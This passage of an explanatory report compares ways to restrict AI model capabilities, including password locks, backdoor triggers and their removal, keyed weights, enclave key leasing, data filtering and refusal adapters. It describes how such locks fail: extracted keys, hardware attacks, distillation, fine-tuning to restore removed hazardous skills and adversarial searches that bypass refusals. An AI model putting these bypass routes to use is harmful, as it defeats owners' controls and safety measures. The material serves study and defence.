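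In one test, this simple version also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests, by 14 percentage points, because b overlapped with the directions involved in refusing. Kim and colleagues therefore added steps that preserve those directions, which reduced the increase to about 6 points. Their method reduced the models' general ability by less than 1 per cent on average. It worked least well on triggers that caused a refusal, which still succeeded on up to 15.5 per cent of prompts. It may also work less well on password locks built on refusals, because their passwords also act on refusing, though in the opposite direction.

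An owner who wants to replace a password must also ensure that the new one survives the removal of the old one. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained models with eight backdoors and then removed them one at a time. Twenty training steps that included about 200 passages containing the trigger were enough to suppress the targeted backdoor. The same training without those passages left all eight working.

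Removing one trigger often disabled others too. In Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, training the model to ignore a trigger for German also suppressed the trigger for French, and removing the triggers for capital or small letters had the same effect. Triggers for a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other kinds. Bouger and colleagues found that a removal spread to another trigger when it changed the model's internal numbers much as removing that trigger directly would have. Their triggers were all three uncommon words, so the models may have partly learned to ignore strings of that form.

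Two passwords for the same capability would probably resemble each other at least as much as the German and French triggers did. An owner would have to simultaneously train the model to refuse the old password and accept the new one, then test both. Neither group of researchers tried this.

### New releases of public weights

An owner who runs a model on a server can replace it with a retrained one. Once the weights are public, though, the leaked key will always work on old copies. The owner can still release a new version with a new key, and how much work that takes depends on the lock.

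A tiered model is hard to re-key because the developer must choose the list of swaps before pretraining. El Feghali and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could adapt a finished model to a list it wasn't pretrained with. They applied such a list to an ordinary 180-million-parameter model, then trained the rearranged model on two billion tokens of Spanish. Its prediction error on public English text started above 5 nats, compared with about 3.1 for a tiered model with its key. The error fell during training but never reached the tiered model's level.

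A new key therefore appears to require new pretraining, although a longer repair might do better. Pretraining the 650-million-parameter model took about three and a half days on eight data-centre processors, while teaching Spanish to the keyed arrangement took about ten hours.

The owner could stop the old list from working with much less effort by shuffling the neurons within every layer, but this would give no protection. The order of neurons within a layer does not affect what the layer calculates, so the owner could publish the shuffled file and rewrite the list to match the new positions. The old list would then swap the wrong neurons. But the new file would contain the same weights in a different order, so anyone with both files could match the neurons by their weights and translate the old list into the new one.

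An owner who planned ahead could pretrain a model with spare keys. The model with three levels of access uses three keys with one set of weights, and its pretraining took about 16 hours instead of 12. After a leak, the owner could go back to the version saved before any private training, teach it the private material using a combination that includes an unused key, and publish the result. The leaked key alone should not unlock any private material in the new release. This is an inference from the design, since El Feghali and colleagues used the three keys only for levels of access.

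The spare key would also be less secret than the first. Private training changes only the weights that a key moves, so someone could compare the old and new releases to see which heads and neurons had changed. If they then removed those listed in the leaked key, the ones in the new key would remain. They would still have to find out how the new key paired them.

AdaLoc makes it easier to issue a new key, because the owner can retrain only the values that the locked file replaces with zeros and send those to authorised users. Wang and colleagues write that changing the key after each update stops people from using an exposed key on later revisions.

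Issuing a new key for a revised model protects whatever the revision adds. But the old key still works on the same locked file and produces the old model, so the new key doesn't stop a thief who wants something the old model could already do. Wang and colleagues leave rotating or revoking a compromised key to future work.

Zeroing a different set of weights could make things worse. Wang and colleagues show that AdaLoc can also randomly select the 5 per cent of weights it zeroes from the most influential 10 per cent. If an owner locked the same model twice in this way, with different random choices, and published both files, each file would contain about half of the values missing from the other. An outsider could combine them to recover all but about 2.5 per cent of the weights without any key.

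An encrypted adapter is the easiest to re-key, because the owner only has to encrypt the same file with a new key. Someone who has only the old key can't open the new download, but they can still open the old one and get the same adapter.

### Leasing the key to approved hardware

Enclaves could give the owner of distributed weights some of the control that a hosted service provides. The owner distributes encrypted weights, and a program inside the enclave decrypts and runs them without writing them anywhere else. Before sending the decryption key, the owner has to check that it is going to a genuine enclave running the right program, a process called attestation.

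*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works on a machine with an Intel processor and Nvidia graphics chips, the kind that run most large models. With a server that hands out decryption keys, the exchange would go roughly like this:

1. The processor calculates a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded. It signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The graphics chip produces a signed report of its own.
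2. The enclave sends both reports to the owner's server, along with a random number that the server has just issued, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
3. The server checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program.
4. If everything matches, the server encrypts the decryption key so that only that enclave can read it.

The owner can issue the decryption key on a short lease. When the lease ends, the approved program erases the key and the decrypted weights unless the owner's server has renewed it. To revoke access, the owner refuses the next renewal. With 24-hour leases, a customer loses access within a day of the owner's decision. The program needs a source of time that the customer can't alter, such as regular signed messages from the owner's server. Shorter leases cut off a thief sooner, but a customer such as a hospital would also lose its model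 sooner if its internet connection failed.

Running a model this way slows it only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a machine processes 4 to 7 per cent less text in the same time. It is harder on phones, because their secure areas hold only a few megabytes. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes a system called TZ-LLM, which gets round this limit by decrypting a model's layers as it needs them.

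Companies already offer services based on enclaves. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes a policy listing the approved model, software and system prompt, so that outsiders can check what is running. It also mentions a technical approach to the same problem that Anthropic has published. Google runs its Gemini models in enclaves for its Private AI Compute service.

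These services mostly run in large companies' data centres, but a model lock for open distribution would have to work on machines that customers own. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using secure hardware to tie licensed weights to one device, so that a customer couldn't transfer them to another.

### When the enclave fails

A customer who owns the machine has physical access to its hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, cites three recent attacks that exploit the connection between the processor and its memory: BadRAM, published in 2025, and Battering RAM and TEE.fail, published in 2026. The last two use a device placed between the processor and the memory. A cloud company can guard against this by controlling who enters its buildings, but a model owner has no control over who enters a customer's server room.

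Other attacks use only software. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites several on Intel's and AMD's enclaves, including Heckler, which breaks in by sending malicious interrupts to the protected program. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) concludes that outsiders can't thoroughly check the security of Nvidia's system because it is complex and lacks public specifications.

An attack reported in May 2026 affects revocation directly. When researchers find a fault in a processor's built-in software, the manufacturer issues an update, and a key server should refuse machines that still run the old version. AMD therefore gives each version its own signing key, derived from a chain of secrets. If s_n is the secret for version n, then

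$$s_{n-1} = H(s_n)$$

where H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. New software can calculate the secrets of older versions, but old software can't calculate those of newer ones. A machine with outdated software therefore shouldn't be able to pass as an updated one.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors using software alone. Anyone who has that secret can work down the chain to calculate the signing key for any version. They could then sign a report that a faulty machine is up to date, and a key server that relied on the report would send that machine the decryption key.

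The owner can respond by refusing every processor of that type, but this also cuts off honest customers until they buy new processors. It has no effect on weights that somebody has already copied out of an enclave. A decrypted copy runs without a lease, so one successful attack on one machine is enough to end the owner's control over that version of the model.

### Excluding players from film discs

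Film studios have faced a similar problem since the 1990s. They sell encrypted discs that they can't recall, and every player needs a key to decrypt them.

DVDs used an encryption system called CSS, in which each disc carried its own key encrypted about 400 times, once for each of the player keys that manufacturers held. If one player key leaked, the studios could leave its entry off future discs. In 1999, programmers found the key in a software player made by Xing and released DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. Leaving out Xing's entry would have achieved little, because CSS used 40-bit keys and a weak cipher, and once its workings were public, cryptanalysts soon found the other player keys too.

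Its successor for HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, AACS, used strong encryption and a better way of excluding players, called subset-difference revocation. Dalit Naor, Moni Naor and Jeff Lotspiech published the method in 2001. It arranges the players at the ends of a branching tree. Each group of players has its own key and consists of the players below one branching point, except those below a lower point. Every player stores secrets that let it calculate the keys of the groups it belongs to, but no others.

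With eight players, the tree divides them into pairs (1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8) and then into two groups of four. To exclude players 1 and 3, the studio encrypts the disc's key three times. Each encrypted copy is called a header.

| Group that gets a header | Players able to read it |
|---|---|
| All eight except players 1 to 4 | 5, 6, 7 and 8 |
| Players 1 and 2, except 1 | 2 |
| Players 3 and 4, except 3 | 4 |

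Excluding r players never takes more than

$$2r - 1$$

headers, however many players there are. With a million players, excluding 1,000 takes at most 1,999 headers, or about 32 kilobytes at 16 bytes each. Encrypting the key separately for each remaining player would take 999,000. The price is that each player has to store about 200 secrets.

The players also never have to contact anyone, because each new disc carries the headers they need. A model owner could publish an encrypted adapter the same way and leave out a laboratory that had leaked its key. With only 200 laboratories, though, the owner wouldn't need the tree, because 199 separate headers would take about 3 kilobytes.

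AACS could block a player only from new discs. In late 2006 and early 2007, hackers extracted keys from the memory of computers running software players. The body that licensed AACS revoked the affected keys in April 2007, and people with those players had to install updates. By late May, hackers had published a key for the new discs. Old discs kept their original headers, so the revoked keys still opened them. Once somebody had decrypted a film, people could play copies of it without a key.

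Revocation also works better for films than for models. A player whose key has been revoked can't play new films, and each new film is a different work. A new release of a locked model may have mostly the same reserved capability as the last one, so a thief who can still unlock the last one misses only the improvements. Missing them might matter for a commercial model that improves every few months, but it matters much less for a dangerous capability that could already cause harm.

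### One leak in three settings

Suppose that on 1 March an employee of an authorised laboratory copies whatever gives the laboratory access, then posts it online on 4 March. The owner finds the post on 6 March. In the enclave setting, the owner leases keys for 24 hours at a time, and only to machines the laboratories have registered.

| Date | Hosted service | Public tiered model | Encrypted weights in enclaves |
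|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The employee copies an account credential. | The employee copies the list of swaps. | The employee copies the credential that requests leases. |
| 4 March | Strangers log in as the laboratory. | Strangers unlock their own copies. | Strangers request leases, and the server refuses their unregistered machines. |
| 6 March | The owner cancels the credential, and access stops. | The owner removes the download, but existing copies still work. | The owner stops renewing the laboratory's leases. |
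| 7 March | The laboratory receives a new credential. | The owner begins pretraining a replacement. | The last lease ends. |
| September | Nothing remains to repair. | The replacement is out, and the old copies still work with the old key. | The laboratory has had new leases since March. |

On the hosted service, the employee had five days of improper access and strangers had two. Better monitoring could have shortened both periods. With the tiered model, finding the leak a day earlier would have helped only if nobody had copied the key by then.

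The enclave column applies only if the hardware protected the decrypted weights. If the employee had instead attached a device to the laboratory's server on 2 March and copied them, everyone who received the copy could have kept using it even after the owner stopped renewing the leases on 6 March. Unlike people with the public tiered model, they would not have needed a key.

### Copies trained from answers

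Even on the hosted service, the owner may cancel the credential too late. Somebody with access can collect a model's answers and train another model on them to give it similar abilities, which is called distillation. If the stolen account in the example sent 20,000 questions a day for five days before the owner closed it, the thief would have 100,000 answers. A model trained on those answers has its own weights and doesn't use the owner's key, so revoking the key has no effect on it.

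Cheng and colleagues prove that no lock can be perfectly secure against someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers. They also show how the number of answers relates to the quality of the copy. Under their assumptions, the copy's average squared error is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of answers N satisfies

$$N \geq C\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

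Here d measures how complicated the range of possible models is, and C is a constant. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many answers. The formula doesn't give a safe limit for a real language model, because C and d are unknown and the proof assumes the attacker is training a type of model that can match the original exactly.

A thief may need far fewer answers than training a model from scratch would take, because a capable open-weight model can already write and reason and needs to learn only the reserved skill. If the thief also has a password-locked copy of the same model, one good answer may be enough, as Greenblatt and colleagues found with their coding model.

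Enclaves don't stop someone from training a copy of the model on its answers, because authorised users have to be able to read those answers. The owner can limit how many answers each account or machine receives, which works even before anyone notices a leak. But a laboratory that uses the model for daily research might collect enough answers in a few months of normal work to train a good copy, and a limit low enough to prevent that could make the model useless for the research.

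## Leaving less for a key to unlock

A leaked key adds only the difference between what people can do with the unlocked model and what they could already do without the key. If a model solves 90 per cent of a set of tasks with its key and 80 per cent without, a leak adds 10 percentage points. An owner can limit the damage in advance by keeping the capability out of the published weights, or by never publishing the weights.

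### Removing the training data

The most direct method is to leave the relevant text out of training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with the biology behind biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and filtered that biology out of the training text for some of them.

The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and passes those with fewer than two, about 92 per cent of documents. A small language model then reads the rest and rejects those that look dangerous. This filtering takes less than 1 per cent as much computing as training. A stricter version skips the second stage and discards everything the blocklist catches, about 8 per cent of the main training documents.

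Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test that doesn't show the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

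The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the removed subjects by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about those subjects. The models still resisted this training at the end, whereas defences added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of those defences, circuit-breaking, failed even when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text. Training on Wikipedia had no effect on the filtered models, because they had no hidden knowledge to restore.

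This attack was large by the standards of the field, but it took only about 17 hours on two data-centre processors and used roughly 0.05 per cent as much text as the original training. A well-funded group could spend a hundred times more, but it would be teaching the model biology from scratch, with no head start from the published weights.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using what it reads in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about published biology papers and gave the models each question with the paper's abstract. The filtered models did well. Circuit-breaking made the models worse at this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. It could add more if the hard part is combining fifty papers.

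Filtering has had mixed results elsewhere. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works best for removing an entire scientific field, and less well for niche topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. They also cite a study that found filtering ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. They consider it an open question whether filtering can remove offensive hacking skills while leaving defensive security skills intact.

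### What remained in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI provided some evidence on that question in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about three trillion parameters. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's skill at exploiting software flaws had risen steadily during the later stages of training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the training text and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. It removed both, kept the general coding exercises, and compared the resulting model with one trained with both left in.

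The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program, a short hint and three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other open models.

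| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |

Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.2 points on its predecessor. The removal took back 9.5 of them, about a sixth.

One likely reason is that Moonshot intervened late. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the model inherited whatever K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered the training data from the start. Another likely reason is that exploiting a flaw takes much the same skill as fixing one, since both often require following a large program closely.

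The remaining 81 per cent comes with the download, so anyone who has the model can use it without a key or an approved account. An attacker can also make more than three attempts, and can fine-tune the model on published accounts of real attacks to regain some of what Moonshot removed.

If Moonshot had released this model and put the stronger version behind a key, a leak would have added at most 9.5 points on this test. The gap is small because most of the skill would already have been public, so the leak would have been harmless only if the public model was harmless too.

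According to Maier, Moonshot defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, so releasing it doesn't extend what attackers can do. The company also says that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

The UK AI Security Institute has since tested the model on simulated computer networks. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three new networks, though neither completed the hardest. K3 had been much weaker. According to NIST, it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on another simulated network, while the most capable American models completed 28.5.

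### Parts that the owner can withhold

Removing data takes the capability away from everyone. A developer who wants approved users to keep it can confine the capability to a separate part of the model and publish only the rest.

O'Brien and colleagues mention a simple version for companies that run models on their own servers. The company trains the model on filtered text and connects it to a database of sensitive papers only when a trusted user is asking. Filtered models can still use information supplied to them, so only trusted users get informed answers.

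El Feghali and colleagues compare their swap-based design with two others in which the separate part consists of weights. AdapterSwap (2024) trains one adapter for each collection of documents. For each question, a search program selects relevant adapters from those the user may access. FlexOlmo (2025) is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router sends each token to a few of several interchangeable blocks, called experts. Organisations can train experts independently on their own data, and whoever runs the model can include or omit each one.

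Designs like these can completely separate public and private *data*. If the developer keeps the base weights fixed while training an adapter, the private documents don't affect those weights, so no attack on the public file can recover the documents from it.

The separation between *subjects* is less complete. A base model trained on public virology papers contains some knowledge of virology, no matter which adapters the owner withholds. To confine a whole subject, the developer must also sort out the public text about it, and sorting hundreds of millions of documents always leaves mistakes.

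Gradient routing, which Cloud and co-authors proposed in 2024, tries to tolerate those mistakes. The developer trains a single model on everything but controls which weights each example may change:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, m_i(x)\, \frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

Here θ_i is one weight, ℓ(x) is the prediction error on example x, and η sets the size of each adjustment. The mask m_i(x) is 1 if the example may change that weight and 0 otherwise. For a passage labelled as virology, the mask is 1 only for weights in a reserved block, so the model stores what it learns from the passage in that block. The developer deletes or withholds the block after training.

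A toy model with two weights illustrates the effect of unlabelled virology passages. Its output is w + m, where w is an ordinary weight and m is the reserved one. Both start at zero, and the right answer for virology is 10. Labelled passages can change only m, and suppose they raise it to 9. An unlabelled passage can then change both weights, but the output is only 1 short of the right answer. Training splits the correction equally, leaving w at 0.5 and m at 9.5. Removing m then leaves an output of 0.5.

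If the developer had instead deleted the labelled passages and trained a model with only w, the unlabelled ones would have raised w to 10. The reserved block absorbs most, but not all, of what the model learns from the unlabelled passages.

Experiments on small models partly support this. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used an improved form of gradient routing to remove biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, this method removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. Restoring the biology took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a standard method that trains a finished model to forget. The separation is still only partial, unlike the exact one an adapter gives, and it may differ in a model a thousand times larger.

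The owner can't recall a leaked module, just as they can't recall a leaked key. Anyone who has the module can attach it to any copy of the base model. AdapterSwap's permission-checking program can't prevent this, because a thief doesn't have to run it.

Giving the module to 200 laboratories is therefore as risky as giving them all a key. If the module stays on the owner's server, there is only one copy to steal, but the laboratories have to send their questions to the owner.

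### Refusals attached at login

Once the questions go to the owner's server, the owner doesn't need to split the model. Locket, a system that He and colleagues built for companies selling features separately, keeps one complete model and attaches adapters that make it refuse, whereas adapters usually add abilities.

Each feature has its own refusal adapter. When a customer logs in, the server looks up which features the account has paid for and attaches the adapters for the rest. A customer who has bought mathematics but not database queries or summarising gets a model that refuses those last two. Attaching an adapter takes about a second, and answers are no slower afterwards. With four features, the company trains four adapters instead of the 15 models it would need for a separate one per combination.

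To make the refusals hard to bypass through prompting, training includes a simulated attack. For each locked question, a program looks for the small change to the model's internal numbers that would make it most likely to answer. Training then teaches the model to refuse despite that change. A second training objective keeps the model's behaviour in general conversation close to the original.

Combining several refusals caused a problem. Their effects added up until the model answered every prompt with "Sorry, sorry". He and colleagues therefore limit the strength of the combined adapter in each layer:

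$$\Delta W \leftarrow \Delta W \cdot \min\left(1,\; \frac{\tau \max_i \lVert \Delta W_i \rVert}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert}\right)$$

The double bars denote an adapter's strength, which is the most it can stretch any set of internal numbers, and τ is a setting of at most 1. If two adapters of strength 1 push in the same direction, their sum has strength 2. With τ at 0.8, the formula scales the sum down to strength 0.8.

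The locked features scored zero in every combination the researchers tried, which they report as 100 per cent refusal. They put the loss on the remaining features at under 7 per cent, but that figure is in percentage points, and the relative loss can be larger. Llama 3 scored 0.28 on mathematics with nothing locked and 0.21 with database queries and general knowledge locked, so a customer who had paid for mathematics would have had a model that scored a quarter lower. The researchers attribute this drop to mathematics questions in the general knowledge test, and the other combinations mostly did better.

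Automated searches for adversarial prompts succeeded at most 5 per cent of the time, compared with up to 97 per cent against the researchers' own password lock. At that 5 per cent rate, a customer willing to run such a search could still unlock one question in twenty, which is tolerable for a summarising feature but much less so for virology.

All of these results assume that customers never hold the weights. A customer who had them could run the base model, which contains every feature, without the adapters. The arrangement also fails open, so if a software fault stops the server from attaching an adapter, the customer gets the locked feature free.

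Locket has no unlocking password for customers to share, but access depends on their login instead, so they can still lend their accounts or have them stolen.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic sells its strongest public model in much this way. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

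The policy began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to secure their own software. In June it launched Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The stronger model keeps all its abilities, but they are not used to answer those requests.

An outsider who steals an approved organisation's login can use Mythos until Anthropic notices, but does not get a copy of the model's weights. No key can turn Fable into Mythos on someone's laptop. The serious loss would be theft of the weights, because both products use the same ones, and anyone who had them could run the model without the safeguards that make it Fable.

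Approval also protects a capability only until people can get it elsewhere. AISI estimated in July that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on offensive hacking, and K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5. By then, a stolen Mythos 5 login would have given an attacker little advantage over downloading K3.1 Pro for free on the three networks where the two models performed alike.

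### What each design costs

| Design | Who goes without the capability | Can approved users run it privately? | What a leak gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Everyone | No approved version exists | Nothing, as there is no key |
| Module given to approved users | Everyone else | Yes | The module, permanently |
| Lock on the provider's server | Everyone else | No | Use of an account until the provider closes it |
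| Keyed open weights | Everyone else | Yes | The capability in every copy, permanently |

Filtering affects a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner equally, and either can work around it by pasting papers into the prompt or fine-tuning the model. The blocklist also removes harmless biology. A security team using K3.1 Pro to check its own code loses the same 9.5 points as an attacker.

Server-side locks spare legitimate users that loss but stop them from using the model privately. A hospital may have good reasons, or a legal duty, not to send patient records to another company. Enclaves on the provider's machines reduce the exposure, but the provider still decides who counts as a legitimate researcher, what access costs and when to retire a model. OpenAI used this kind of control to withdraw its faulty GPT-4o update, and a provider could also use it to withdraw a model in the middle of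 a five-year study.

Withholding a model's weights also limits outside scrutiny. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute says open weights allow wider adversarial testing and make the market less concentrated, but it also lists not publishing a high-risk system as a strong defence.

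Keyed open weights are meant to avoid this choice. The public gets a complete, useful model to study and adapt. The hospital also gets the reserved part, and runs it on its own computers without sending out patient records. If the developer goes bankrupt or changes its terms, both copies keep working. El Feghali and colleagues add that the developer has only one file to maintain, where it might otherwise have several.

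How much sense it makes to publish a locked model depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. A company that was going to publish everything loses little by locking the most sensitive part, even if the lock might fail, because a leak would only release what it had planned to release anyway. But if the company would have kept the model on its own servers, publishing a locked version turns a manageable risk into a permanent one.

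Locking also makes more sense when the locked material loses its value quickly. A publisher's licensed archive of financial news might be worth protecting for a year, and a leak after that would cost the publisher only a few subscriptions. For hacking, if open models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months, a lock that held for six months would cover most of the period in which the key was worth stealing. Nobody has yet shown that a lock on a large open model can hold that long. The tiered models that El Feghali and colleagues tested had at most 650 million parameters, and K3.1 Pro has more than four thousand times as many.
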